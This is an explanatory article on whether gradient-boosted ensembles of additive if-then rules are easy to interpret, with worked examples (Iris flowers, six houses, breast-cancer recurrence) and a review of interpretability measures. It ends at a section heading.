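# Are boosted ensembles of local decision rules easier to interpret?

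## Rules, boosting and the claim about local patterns

A rule ensemble is a machine-learning model that predicts by adding up numbers, each attached to an if-then rule. A program learns the rules from past cases with known outcomes, such as used cars and their prices, or patients and whether they developed diabetes. Gradient boosting, a general method that builds a model piece by piece, can learn such ensembles, and the researchers who develop them often call them interpretable. They usually argue that each rule describes only part of the data and that a person can read it without the others.

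### What a rule ensemble computes

The smallest part of a rule is a condition, a single test on an input, such as "age at least 60". A rule joins one or more conditions with AND and carries a number. If all the conditions hold for a case, the rule fires (it is then an active rule for that case) and the model adds the number to its prediction. If any condition fails, the rule adds nothing. The cases that satisfy all of a rule's conditions are its coverage, which one can give as a set or as a share of the data. In symbols, a model with r rules is

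f(x) = b0 + b1 q1(x) + ... + br qr(x)

where x stands for the inputs of one case, each q is 1 if its rule fires and 0 otherwise, and each b after the first is a rule's contribution, also called its weight. The constant b0 applies to every case. When the outcome is a number, f(x) is the prediction. When the outcome is yes or no, f(x) is a score, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) turns it into a probability.

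*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small model trained with ordinary gradient boosting on the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements. The model estimates whether a flower is versicolor, one of the three species in the data.

| Contribution | Conditions (lengths in cm) |
|---|---|
| +0.06 | none (the constant) |
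| −2.84 | petal width at most 1.16 AND sepal width at least 3 |
| −2.56 | petal width at least 1.6 |
| −1.53 | petal length at least 5.32 AND petal width at most 1.9 |
| +2.39 | petal length at least 3.9 AND petal length at most 4.64 AND petal width at most 1.5 |

For a flower with petals 4.5 cm long and 1.4 cm wide, only the last rule fires. The score is 0.06 + 2.39 = 2.45, which gives a probability of about 92%. For petals 5.5 cm long and 1.8 cm wide, two rules fire. The score is 0.06 − 2.56 − 1.53 = −4.03, which gives a probability of just under 2%.

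The numbers in the table are changes to a score, not predictions. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Słowiński (2010) explain in *ENDER* that for a numerical outcome, a rule's contribution is the change in the predicted value, while for a yes-or-no outcome, its sign gives the class the rule favours and its size gives the strength. The same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. On a flower with petals 5.5 by 1.5 cm, only the rule about long petals is active, and its contribution of −1.53 lowers the probability of versicolor from 51% to 19%. On the flower with petals 5.5 by 1.8 cm, the rule about wide petals fires too, and the same −1.53 lowers the probability from about 8% to under 2%. Wherever the rule about long petals fires, it multiplies the odds by e^(−1.53), or about 0.22. The constant is also easy to misread, because the learning program recomputed it together with all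 the other contributions. Taken alone, it corresponds to a probability of 51%, although only a third of the flowers are versicolor.

### Lists, sets and trees

Ordered rule lists ("if ..., else if ...") also consist of rules but combine them differently. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the prediction, so the meaning of each rule depends on all those above it. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, show a list learned from medical records whose third line predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over with a scaled body-mass index of at least 0.2. The first two lines already cover smokers with a respiratory illness and patients flagged for depression risk, so the third applies only to patients who meet its age and body-mass conditions and are in neither group.

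An unordered rule set has no "else". *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) describes sets that classify a case as positive if any rule holds. When a set has rules for several classes, two rules that apply to the same case can predict different classes, so the model needs a tie-breaker. It also needs a default class for cases that no rule covers. The models of Lakkaraju and colleagues used the tie-breaker or the default 14% to 22% of the time, depending on the dataset.

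In a decision tree, each case follows exactly one path from the first test to a final answer. Each path can be written as a rule, but no two of these rules apply to the same case. Behzadimanesh and colleagues consider this a handicap, because a few simple rules can produce complex behaviour only if they overlap. An additive ensemble allows overlap and doesn't need a way to choose between rules, because it adds up the outputs of all the rules that apply to a case.

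A boosted tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees, fits the same formula once its paths are written as rules. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) took 500 trees with six end points each and, by also counting paths that stop partway, got ten rules from each tree, or 5,000 in all. Their fitting step typically gave only about a tenth of the rules a nonzero contribution, which still leaves hundreds. Any one of them is about as easy to understand as a line of the Iris table, but few people would call the whole collection interpretable.

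### Boosting and accuracy

Gradient boosting builds the sum one term at a time. It starts from the best single constant and calculates the direction and size of the correction each training case needs. Then it searches for a rule that covers cases needing similar corrections. With a numerical outcome and squared error, the correction is the observed value minus the current prediction, and the new rule's contribution is the average of these differences over the cases it covers. The program adds the rule and repeats the search on the remaining error. Some variants keep the earlier contributions fixed, while others recompute all of them after each addition, which is called refitting.

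A model can be as short as a single constant, but a short model is of little use if it predicts badly. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on test cases that were not used in training. The test error, or test risk, is the average penalty over those cases. For numerical outcomes, the penalty is usually the squared difference between prediction and truth. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is often the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A prediction of 92% for versicolor incurs a penalty of 0.08 if the flower is versicolor and about 2.5 if it is not.

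Test errors for car prices and for flowers are on different scales. Normalized risk makes them comparable by dividing the model's test error by that of a model that always predicts the same value. A normalized risk of 0 means the predictions are perfect, 1 means the rules do no better than the constant prediction, and anything above 1 means they do worse. The Iris ensemble above is the smallest from its method with a normalized risk of 0.5 or less.

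For numerical outcomes, many papers instead report R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model predicts. R² is roughly one minus the normalized risk under squared error, so a normalized risk of 0.3 corresponds to an R² of about 0.7. The match is not exact because the constant may come from either the training data or the test data.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two positive and three negative cases form six positive-negative pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, adding 1 to every score changes every predicted probability but leaves the AUC the same. A model can therefore rank cases well and still give badly wrong probabilities. An AUC of 0.8 and an R² of 0.8 measure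 different things.

### Where the claim comes from

A local pattern is a regularity that holds in part of the data. David Hand organised a workshop in 2002, and Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre that held a seminar on local patterns in 2004, credits him with proposing them as a field of research. Programs could already search databases for such regularities, such as items that often occur together, but they returned far too many. Knobbe (2008), in *An Introduction to LeGo*, described patterns as half-products, because it is easy to find more of them than anyone can handle and end users want a solution for the whole problem. As a remedy, *From Local Patterns to Global Models*, by Knobbe, Crémilleux and colleagues, proposed finding many patterns, selecting a small and varied subset, and combining that subset into a global model.

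They expected the wide search to improve accuracy, and ease of reading was not their main motive. They thought it infeasible for a person to inspect more than a handful of patterns, though they allowed that a few well-chosen ones might be worth inspecting.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) make the claim about understanding most plainly in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They describe rule models as collections of local patterns and write that the individual patterns are "often easier to grasp than the complete predictive theory". Following *From Local to Global Patterns* (Fürnkranz, 2005), they add that a rule set is a global model, while the one rule that fires for a case can serve as a local explanation of that case. But they also complain that many researchers take the interpretability of rule models for granted, and they use experiments on readers'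 preferences to dispute the assumption that shorter rules are always better.

They support the claim by citing Lakkaraju and colleagues, who argued that people can read an unordered set one rule at a time and see how each rule works. That argument depends on a premise that does not hold for boosted ensembles. Lakkaraju and colleagues require each rule to predict accurately on its own, and their learning method penalises overlap because the reader must also know the tie-breaker wherever two rules overlap. Rules in an additive ensemble overlap freely, and a rule that boosting adds late corrects the error left by earlier rules.

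The patterns of Knobbe and colleagues were similarly independent, since the search for each one ignored the others. Dembczyński and colleagues noticed that boosted rules differ here, because boosting chooses every rule to improve the model as a whole. They saw this as an advantage over older methods, which set the weights as if the rules were independent. They are surely right about prediction, but the dependence between rules is a drawback for someone who wants to read only one. Dembczyński and colleagues also point out that experts in medicine and economics often use scoring schemes of the same additive form, so the arithmetic will be familiar to some readers.

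*Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2024) describes additive rule ensembles as "modular", meaning that a person can interpret one rule at a time, and "simulatable", meaning that a person can work out each rule's output in their head. It adds that the ensembles are actually interpretable only if the number and size of the rules are limited. Friedman and Popescu (2008) went further, arguing that each rule is easy to understand, and so is its influence on individual predictions and on the model as a whole.

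### Three things the claim can mean

Friedman and Popescu's sentence runs together abilities that can come apart: reading one rule, tracing one prediction and understanding the whole model.

Understanding one rule means knowing which cases it covers and how much it changes the score. This takes seconds for any line of the Iris table, and would take no longer if the table had a thousand lines. But the reader learns only that rule's contribution, not what else determines the final prediction.

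To trace one prediction, a reader finds every rule that is active for the case and adds up their contributions. In the Iris ensemble, this means checking at most eight conditions and adding a few numbers. The work grows with the number of rules, but a computer can list the active ones, and there may be few of them even in a large ensemble.

*No silver bullet*, a 2023 article on models that researchers regard as interpretable, describes a stricter version of the same task. The person must find, by inspection, a set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, none of which can be left out. For the flower with petals 5.5 by 1.8 cm, two rules are active and one of them mentions petal length, but the width alone guarantees the prediction. At 1.8 cm, the only rule with a positive contribution cannot fire, and the score cannot rise above −2.50. To see this, a reader has to consider the rules that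 did not fire as well as those that did.

Understanding the whole model means knowing what it would predict in every possible case. The four Iris rules can fire or not fire in 16 combinations, but some conditions exclude each other, which leaves eight. Versicolor gets a probability above one half in only two of the eight, when the last rule fires alone and when no rule fires. No single line of the table shows that versicolor is the likely class when no rule fires. Ten rules have up to 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, although exclusions may rule out most of them.

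Having many rules can therefore make the whole model much harder to understand, even though each rule stays about as easy to read. The number of rules a boosted ensemble needs to predict well and the overlap in their coverage both vary by dataset.

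## How gradient boosting learns rules one at a time

Finding the best possible ensemble of ten rules would require comparing every combination of ten rules, which is impractical on all but tiny datasets. Boosting instead adds one good rule at a time. Mason, Baxter and colleagues (1999), in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, described this as a way of reducing a loss step by step. Each step adds a function to the model, where an ordinary optimiser would change some numbers. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, developed gradient boosting with decision trees as the added functions, and already called the results "interpretable procedures".

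### The algorithm

Rule learners use gradient boosting with single rules instead of trees. Behzadimanesh and colleagues describe the version below, which produced the Iris table in the previous section.

1. Fit the constant, the single value that gives the lowest total loss when the model has no rules.
2. For each training case, compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the case's loss changes as its prediction goes up.
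3. Grow a rule condition by condition, so that the gradients of the cases it covers have as large a sum as possible, ignoring the sign.
4. Refit the constant and all contributions together.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the ensemble reaches the desired number of rules or size.

The formulas depend on the type of outcome. Here y is the observed outcome, f is the model's current output for the case, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is the corresponding probability for a yes-or-no outcome.

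| | Squared loss (numerical outcome) | Logistic loss (y is 1 or 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one case | (y − f)²/2 | −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) |
| Gradient | f − y | p − y |
| First constant | average of y | log(m/(1 − m)), where m is the share of ones |

In both columns, the gradient is the prediction minus the true value. A third of the flowers in the Iris data are versicolor, so the first constant is log(1/2), or about −0.69. Refitting later changes it to 0.06. At the start, every versicolor flower has a gradient of −0.67 and every other flower has a gradient of 0.33.

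The sum in step 3 measures how much a rule could help. If the program raises the predictions of all covered cases by a small amount, the total loss changes by roughly that amount times the sum of their gradients. When the sum is large, whether positive or negative, moving the predictions in the right direction lowers the loss steeply. The sum is large when a rule covers many cases whose predictions are wrong in the same direction, since errors in opposite directions cancel.

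The search in step 3 is greedy. It starts with an empty rule that covers every case and tries adding each condition, pairing every input with every useful threshold. It keeps the best condition, tries every second condition on the cases that remain, and continues until the score stops rising or the rule reaches a length limit. Sorting the cases by each input makes this fast, since a running total then gives the scores of all thresholds in one pass.

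Dembczyński and colleagues point out that the search skips many possible rules because even the first condition has to improve the score by itself. Suppose a model prices small old cars and large new cars too low, and all other cars too high by the same amount. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the errors sum to zero under any single condition on size or age, although two conditions together would pick out a useful group. Some slower searches are guaranteed to find the best rule.

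Step 4 chooses b0, b1, ..., bm to minimise

(sum over all cases of the loss) + λ(b1² + ... + bm²)

with the conditions of all m rules held fixed. The second term discourages extreme contributions, and λ, which the program usually sets by testing several values on held-out training data, controls how strongly. For squared loss this is a least-squares regression with one 0-or-1 input per rule. For logistic loss it is a logistic regression on the same inputs. Both problems are convex, so a standard solver finds the best contributions without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

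### Six houses

A small example shows how refitting changes the numbers. Six houses have 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 rooms and are worth 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 6. The model's only input is the number of rooms, and it uses squared loss with λ = 0. The table gives each house's error, which is its value minus the model's prediction and equals the negative gradient.

| Rooms | Value | Error, constant only | Error, one rule | Error, two rules |
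|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |

The six values add up to 15, so the first constant is 2.5. The program then scores the possible conditions. "Rooms at least 4" gets 1.5, "at least 5" gets 3, "at least 6" gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 4.5, "at least 7" gets 4 and "at least 8" gets 3.5. "At least 6" scores highest. Its complement, "at most 5", has the same score, because the errors of all six houses sum to zero and so the two groups' total errors differ only in sign. If the program takes "at least 6", a second condition would only lower the score ("at least 6 AND at most 7" gets 1), so the rule is complete.

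Refitting finds the best constant and the best value for the rule's contribution together. The three small houses are worth 1 on average and the three large ones 4, so the constant becomes 1 and the rule contributes +3. The model now fits the small houses exactly, overestimates the houses with 6 and 7 rooms by 1, and underestimates the one with 8 rooms by 2.

In the second round, "at least 6" scores −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 and "at least 7" scores 1. "At least 8" scores 2, as do a few other rules, such as "at most 7". If the program picks "at least 8", refitting gives a constant of 1, plus 2 for "at least 6" and 3 for "at least 8". The predictions are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 6, which match the data exactly.

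The rule "rooms at least 6" still covers the same three houses, but its contribution fell from 3 to 2 because the program added another rule. In the one-rule model, the contribution was the difference in average value between large and small houses. In the two-rule model, it is the difference in value between a house with 6 or 7 rooms and a small one, and the second rule accounts for the rest of the largest house's value. Both numbers are correct in their own model, but someone who reads the rule alone can't tell which difference its number represents.

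How the program breaks the tie also affects how the model reads. If the program had chosen "at most 7" instead of "at least 8", refitting would have given a constant of 4, +2 for "at least 6" and −3 for "at most 7". All six predictions would be the same, but the model would start high and subtract for smaller houses instead of starting low and adding for larger ones.

### Other ways to score a rule

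Dembczyński and colleagues built ENDER as a general framework for boosting rules, partly to compare scores. ENDER finds a rule's conditions first, then computes its contribution, and it doesn't refit earlier rules. One of its scores is the gradient sum, which they call gradient descent. Another, which they call gradient boosting after Friedman's method, divides the absolute gradient sum by the square root of the number of cases the rule covers. For squared loss, the rule with the highest such score is the one that reduces the loss most if all earlier contributions stay fixed.

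The division favours narrow rules. Among the six houses, "at least 6" has a gradient-boosting score of 4.5/√3, or 2.6, while "at least 8" has 3.5/√1, or 3.5. The program would therefore start with a rule that covers one house instead of three. Dembczyński and colleagues proved that, from the same starting model, the best rule by gradient sum always covers at least as many cases as the best rule by the gradient-boosting score. In this example, the narrow rule is the more accurate first step, because after refitting it leaves a total squared error of 4.8, compared with 6 for the broad rule.

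Both routes reach an exact fit after two rules, though not always with the same rules. After "at least 8", the gradient-boosting score can lead to "at least 6 AND at most 7" as the second rule. Refitting then gives a constant of 1, +2 for houses with 6 or 7 rooms and +5 for houses with at least 8. In the ensemble above, the "at least 8" rule was worth +3, but both ensembles make the same predictions for all six houses.

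For yes-or-no outcomes, Dembczyński and colleagues gave the gradient sum a more intuitive reading. Give each case a weight equal to the size of its gradient, so that badly predicted cases count for more. Maximising the gradient sum is then the same as minimising

(weight of covered cases that the rule pushes the wrong way) + ½ × (weight of cases the rule leaves out).

They also introduced a score that lets the user change the ½. It measures how much the loss falls when the rule moves the cases it covers by a fixed step β. With the exponential loss, a common alternative to the logistic loss, the factor ½ becomes 1/(1 + e^β), which is 0.45 for a step of 0.2 and 0.27 for a step of 1. A smaller factor lowers the penalty for leaving cases out, so larger steps produce narrower rules with fewer mistakes among the cases they cover.

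To see how this affects accuracy, they generated artificial data in which even a perfect model would misclassify 10% of cases, and trained ensembles of 1,000 rules. With the exponential loss and the safeguards against overfitting described below, the gradient sum gave a test error of 18.7%, a step of 0.2 gave 18.1% and a step of 1 gave 20.7%. The standard errors were between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. On these data, broad rules reduced accuracy only a little, and very narrow rules reduced it more. Broad rules also tend to have fewer conditions, which makes them easier to read.

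### With and without refitting

The table follows the six houses both ways, using the gradient sum to choose rules. The squared error is the total over all houses.

| Rules | With refitting | Squared error | Without refitting | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 2.5 | 19.5 | constant 2.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | constant 1; at least 6: +3 | 6 | add at least 6: +1.5 | 12.75 |
| 2 | constant 1; at least 6: +2; at least 8: +3 | 0 | add at most 7: −1.3 | 4.3 |
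| 3 | (already exact) | 0 | add at least 6 again: +0.87 | 2.05 |

Without refitting, the constant stays at 2.5, which is too high for the small houses, and later rules have to make up for it. In the third round, the program chooses a rule it already has. Refitting prevents such repeats when λ is 0. Once the rules' contributions are jointly optimal, the gradients over each existing rule's coverage sum to zero, since otherwise changing that rule's contribution would reduce the loss further. An existing rule therefore scores zero, as "at least 6" did in the second round above. *Fully-Corrective Gradient Boosting with Squared Hinge* (2020) also notes that many boosting variants can select the same component repeatedly, while fully corrective boosting finds the best combination of everything selected so far. It compares fully corrective boosting to orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds up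 a signal from a few simple components.

A rule's contribution doesn't depend on its local pattern alone, whether or not the program refits. With refitting, it depends on all the other rules. Without refitting, it depends on the rules before it, though it might look easier to read because it stays fixed when later rules are added. For example, +1.5 was the right correction only for a model that consisted of the constant 2.5. After three rounds, the two copies of "at least 6" add up to +2.37, and the rule about houses with at most 7 rooms subtracts 1.3 from the predictions for two of the three houses those copies cover.

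Refitting clearly helps with the houses, but how much it helps in practice depends on how the program picks the next rule. Yang and colleagues give an example with three cases whose outcomes are −10, −6 and 5, in a model without a constant. The first rule covers the first two cases and contributes −8, which leaves errors of −2, 2 and 5. One candidate for the second rule covers only the third case, and another covers the second and third. The narrow candidate has the higher gradient-boosting score, 5 to 4.95, so the program picks it. Refitting then changes nothing, and the mean squared error is 8/3. With the broad candidate, the error would be 1/9, because refitting could move the first rule's contribution from −8 to about −10.3 and so offset the second rule's overcorrection of the second case. The score doesn't account for this adjustment because it is calculated with earlier contributions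 held fixed.

The gradient sum would give the correct choice here, 7 against 5. But Yang and colleagues constructed a set of five cases on which both scores can do arbitrarily worse than a score that accounts for refitting.

They then tested refitting alone on 34 datasets, keeping the gradient-boosting score and the greedy search. Refitting reduced the error of only 57.7% of the ensembles, and the average difference from learning without it was not statistically significant. The gain became clear only in their orthogonal variant, which also changes the score to anticipate refitting. This qualifies the view of Behzadimanesh and colleagues that boosting with refitting is the best variant for models that are both accurate and simple.

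Results for trees are more favourable. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) compares standard boosting with methods that recompute all weights as the ensemble grows, on yes-or-no outcomes. With decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, one of the refitting methods reached state-of-the-art accuracy with significantly fewer trees. Reweighting an ensemble already trained by AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm, could also make it smaller and sometimes more accurate, but it didn't match refitting throughout training. As in Yang and colleagues' example, much of the benefit seems to come from choosing later components with the corrected weights already in place.

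Behzadimanesh and colleagues calculate that refitting a small ensemble takes negligible time compared with the search for conditions, so computing time is no reason to avoid it. That time grows quickly with the number of rules, however. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting trees, computes each weight only once, with a fast approximation, because its designers optimised it for very large models.

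### What accuracy costs the reader

ENDER uses two safeguards against overfitting, which make its models more accurate but harder to read. Shrinkage multiplies each new rule's contribution by a small factor, such as 0.1, so the rule corrects only a little of the error and later rules must correct the rest. Sampling makes the rules differ more from one another, because the program searches for each rule's conditions on a random part of the training data. The program still computes the rule's contribution on all the data, which keeps a rule that happened to suit its sample from getting too much weight.

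In the experiment with artificial data, a shrinkage factor of 0.1 and samples of a quarter of the data reduced the test error of ENDER's best variant from 20.9% to 17.9%. But strong shrinkage requires many rules, and Dembczyński and colleagues write that both shrinkage and sampling make the ensemble less interpretable. They say an ensemble of 1,000 rules is certainly not easy to interpret, but that a user can still read the few rules that apply to any one case.

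They also tried the opposite extreme, limiting ENDER to three rules on data about breast cancer recurrence in 286 patients. They switched off shrinkage and sampling and used a fixed step of 0.6. In the table, a positive contribution moves the prediction towards recurrence.

| Contribution | Conditions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | none (the constant) | 201 | 85 |
| −1.57 | tumour size at most 14.5 AND affected nodes at most 5.5 AND age at least 40 | 34 | 0 |
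| +0.91 | degree of malignancy at least 2.5 AND affected nodes at least 2.5 AND tumour size at most 44 | 27 | 9 |
| −0.96 | tumour size at most 14.5 AND affected nodes at most 5.5 AND tumour not in the centre of the breast | 32 | 0 |

The three rules misclassified 26.9% of patients in cross-validation, in which the program repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. ENDER's ensembles of 500 rules had errors between 27.2% and 28.3%. Neither is much better than always predicting "no recurrence", which gives an error of 29.7%. A short model loses no accuracy here because there is little to learn from these data. Dembczyński and colleagues also chose the step with good performance in mind, which may make the result look better than it is.

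The model is easy to read line by line, but two of its rules show the same effect as the houses. The rules, with contributions of −1.57 and −0.96, share two of their three conditions, and Dembczyński and colleagues remark that the third makes only a slight difference to which patients they cover. They cover 34 and 32 patients, with no mistakes, yet one contribution is more than one and a half times the other. This is probably because the program added the −1.57 rule first. That reduced the covered patients' weight in the exponential loss to about a fifth of what it had been, which left less for the similar rule to correct. A doctor who compared the two rules might conclude that age matters more than the tumour's position, which the data don't show.

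### Several labels at once

Many tasks have more than one yes-or-no outcome, or label, per case. A news article can be about politics, economics, both or neither. *Learning Gradient Boosted Multi-label Classification Rules* (Rapp, Loza Mencía and colleagues, 2020) extended rule boosting to such tasks with a program called BOOMER. Its rules have the usual conditions, but each rule contributes a list of numbers, one per label. A rule about the word "budget" might add 0.8 to the score for politics and 1.1 to the score for economics.

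BOOMER computes these numbers from the gradients and second derivatives of the loss. The second derivatives measure how quickly the gradient changes, which helps determine how large each contribution should be. For a single label, the contribution is −g/(h + λ), where g is the sum of the gradients over the covered cases, h is the sum of their second derivatives and λ again discourages extreme values. If the loss depends on the labels jointly, g becomes a list and h becomes a table H with an entry for each pair of labels. BOOMER then solves the system (H + λI)b = −g for the list of contributions b, where I is the identity matrix. It recomputes the contributions for every condition it tries, and once more on all the training data when the rule is complete, but it doesn't refit earlier rules.

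Whether one rule should cover several labels depends on what counts as a mistake. Hamming loss is the share of individual labels that are wrong, and a program can reduce it by treating each label separately. Subset 0/1 loss counts a case as wrong if any of its labels is wrong, so it matters which labels occur together. On an artificial dataset with six strongly related labels, a model whose rules each predicted all the labels reached its final accuracy after two rules, while a model with single-label rules needed six, one per label. Rapp and colleagues trained both kinds of model on eight real datasets to get whole sets of labels right, and the multi-label rules had the lower subset 0/1 loss on all eight.

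Multi-label rules can therefore shorten an ensemble, though each rule has more numbers to read. Rapp and colleagues name another advantage of rules over trees. In an ensemble of 500 trees, 500 rules apply to every case, one per tree. When rules are learned separately, many can apply where prediction is difficult and few where it is easy.

However, they were not aiming for readability. Their program learned each rule on a random sample of cases, searched only a few random inputs for each new condition and shrank each rule's contribution. They let the tuning procedure choose between 50 and 10,000 rules. The developers write in *Methodology*, part of BOOMER's documentation, that the software, like other ensemble methods, focuses on predictive performance "at the expense of their simplicity and interpretability".

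## Measures used to compare the interpretability of rule models

Researchers who compare rule learners usually judge interpretability by counting a model's parts. Counting is easy and repeatable, but each count is relevant to only some of the three abilities distinguished earlier: reading one rule, tracing one prediction and understanding the whole model. Two counts can also rank the same two models in opposite orders.

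### Counting the parts of a model

The number of rules is the simplest measure, but a rule with one condition counts the same as a rule with six. Adding the number of conditions to the number of rules gives the model's size. The Iris ensemble in the first section has four rules and eight conditions, so its size is 12. Size measures how much someone must read to see the whole model, and the average number of conditions per rule, here two, roughly indicates how hard a single rule is to read. Neither measure reflects how the rules combine, so two models of size 12 can differ greatly in how often their rules overlap.

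Papers use different counting conventions. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) reports the number of terms in a model, where a term is either a rule or a linear term, such as a number multiplied by the patient's age. It also reports the share of terms that are linear or have only one condition, which is one in four for the Iris rules. A rule with two conditions lowers that share as much as a rule with six, and adding short rules raises it even though the model gets longer. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, instead add up the lengths of all the rules. This gives 100 rules with one condition each the same score as one rule with 100 conditions, which they acknowledge is debatable.

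Behzadimanesh and colleagues needed a broader count because their method learns oblique conditions, which compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. Their complexity count is

rules + conditions + variables used in the conditions,

where a variable counts again each time a condition uses it. An ordinary condition uses one variable, so the Iris ensemble scores 4 + 8 + 8 = 20. Their own method reaches the same accuracy target on these data with a single rule. It requires that 0.86 times the petal length minus the sepal width be at least −0.5, that the petal width be at most 1.8 and that the petal length be at most 5.2. This rule has three conditions and uses four variables, so the model scores 1 + 3 + 4 = 8.

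The oblique condition counts as three units, fewer than two ordinary conditions combined, although checking it takes a multiplication and a subtraction. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that the count mainly measures the memory needed to store a model, not the mental effort of working out its predictions. Giving the parts different weights could help, but they left the choice of weights to others.

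### Counting what one prediction requires

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) defines two measures, because a reviewer deciding whether to approve a model and a patient asking about one prediction need different amounts of information. Model inspection units are the number of conditions and direct terms a reviewer must read to check the whole model. A direct term is one that enters the sum without being part of a tree or rule. The Iris ensemble has eight model inspection units. Instance inspection units are the number of conditions a reader consults for one prediction, averaged over the test cases.

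In a tree, the conditions consulted are those on the path the case follows. What to count in a rule ensemble is less clear, because only the active rules contribute to the sum, but a reader has to check the others to know that they are inactive. Krishnamoorthy measured Friedman and Popescu's RuleFit on twelve mostly medical datasets, and it averaged 78 on both measures. The per-prediction count therefore seems to include every rule, active or not, so having few active rules does not lower it. Krishnamoorthy also warns that both measures capture an auditor's workload, not how difficult a condition is or how well the reader knows the field, and calls for studies of review time and decision quality with experts.

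*Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (Kanamori, 2023) counts only the active rules, which are those that produced a given prediction. Kanamori reasons that someone who questions a loan decision needs to know which rules produced it, however many others the model contains. Kanamori's method, LIRE, keeps the average number of active rules low without directly limiting the total. On census data about whether a person earns less than $50,000, Kanamori shows a RuleFit model with eight rules, of which an average of 3.8 are active, and a LIRE model with seven, of which an average of 1.1 are active.

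One man in the data is 39, divorced and works 40 hours a week in a service job. Six RuleFit rules fire for him, but only two LIRE rules, which contribute +1.255 and +0.906 towards a low income. These two rules don't fully explain the prediction, because the LIRE model predicts a low income whenever the contributions add up to more than −1.637, so it would make the same prediction if neither rule had fired. As with the Iris flower in the first section, a full explanation has to include rules that did not fire, in this case those with negative contributions, such as the rules for married people, large capital gains and more than 12 years of education on the data's scale. Kanamori, too, writes that user studies are still needed.

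For some methods, it is also unclear which rules count as "active". SIRUS, which extracts rules from a random forest (a collection of independently trained trees), gives each rule a second value for cases that don't meet its conditions. In the models Krishnamoorthy fitted, all ten SIRUS rules contributed to every prediction, although on average a case met the conditions of only two to four of them.

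Comparing trees with ordered lists and unordered sets raises a similar problem. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure for this called CREP, short for "complexity of rules with empirical probability":

CREP = sum over all rules of (number of conditions × share of training cases the rule covers).

One measure is the average number of conditions behind a prediction. In an ordered list, the count for each rule also includes the conditions of all the rules above it. In an unordered set, the count for the default answer includes the conditions of every rule.

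For example, an ordered list for the six houses from the previous section could predict 6 for houses with at least 8 rooms, otherwise 3 for those with at least 6 rooms, and otherwise 1. It contains only two conditions, but a prediction of 3 or 1 depends on both of them. Its CREP is 1 × 1/6 + 2 × 2/6 + 2 × 3/6, or 1.83. Three separate rules for "at most 5", "at least 6 AND at most 7" and "at least 8" contain four conditions, but their CREP is only 1.33, so each prediction depends on fewer conditions on average.

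CREP gives little weight to complicated rules for rare cases, although a variant that averages separate scores for each class partly corrects this. It also counts all conditions equally, even though the article that introduced it argues that a threshold such as a credit amount of 10,841.5 is harder to understand than a category. As evidence that CREP measures interpretability, the article cites the agreement between the scores and the article's own assessment of rule sets from two datasets. This is a weak test because no outside readers assessed the rule sets.

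### The same predictions with and without overlap

The additive ensemble for the six houses starts with a constant of 1, adds 2 if a house has at least 6 rooms, and adds another 3 if it has at least 8. The three separate rules above make the same predictions without overlapping, so any difference in the scores below comes from how each model is written.

| Measure | Overlapping rules | Non-overlapping rules |
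|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2 | 3 |
| Conditions (equal to model inspection units) | 2 | 4 |
| Size | 4 | 7 |
| Complexity count of Behzadimanesh and colleagues | 6 | 11 |
| Most rules active for any house | 2 | 1 |
| Average active rules per house | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average numbers to add, including the constant | 1.67 | 1 |

The overlapping model does better on every measure of the whole model's size. Individual predictions are easier to trace in the non-overlapping model, because exactly one rule applies to each house and gives its value directly. With overlapping rules, the predicted value of the largest house is the sum 1 + 2 + 3. The average number of active rules favors the overlapping model only because three of the houses activate no rule in it. Their predictions come from the constant, which this measure doesn't count.

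None of these counts measures how much a reader can learn from a single rule alone. For at least 8 rooms, the non-overlapping rule gives the predicted value, 6, while the overlapping rule gives only a correction, +3.

Overlapping rules can make a model much smaller. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no inputs that can occur in any combination, and one single-condition rule per input, each with a nonzero contribution, for a total of ten rules and ten conditions. Changing any one input changes the prediction, so a non-overlapping version needs a separate rule for each of the 1,024 combinations, with ten conditions in each. A reader could still trace any single prediction by finding the one rule that applies, but reading all 10,240 conditions would be impractical. The ten overlapping rules are far easier to understand as a whole, even though a prediction may require summing as many as ten contributions.

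### How to count an Explainable Boosting Machine

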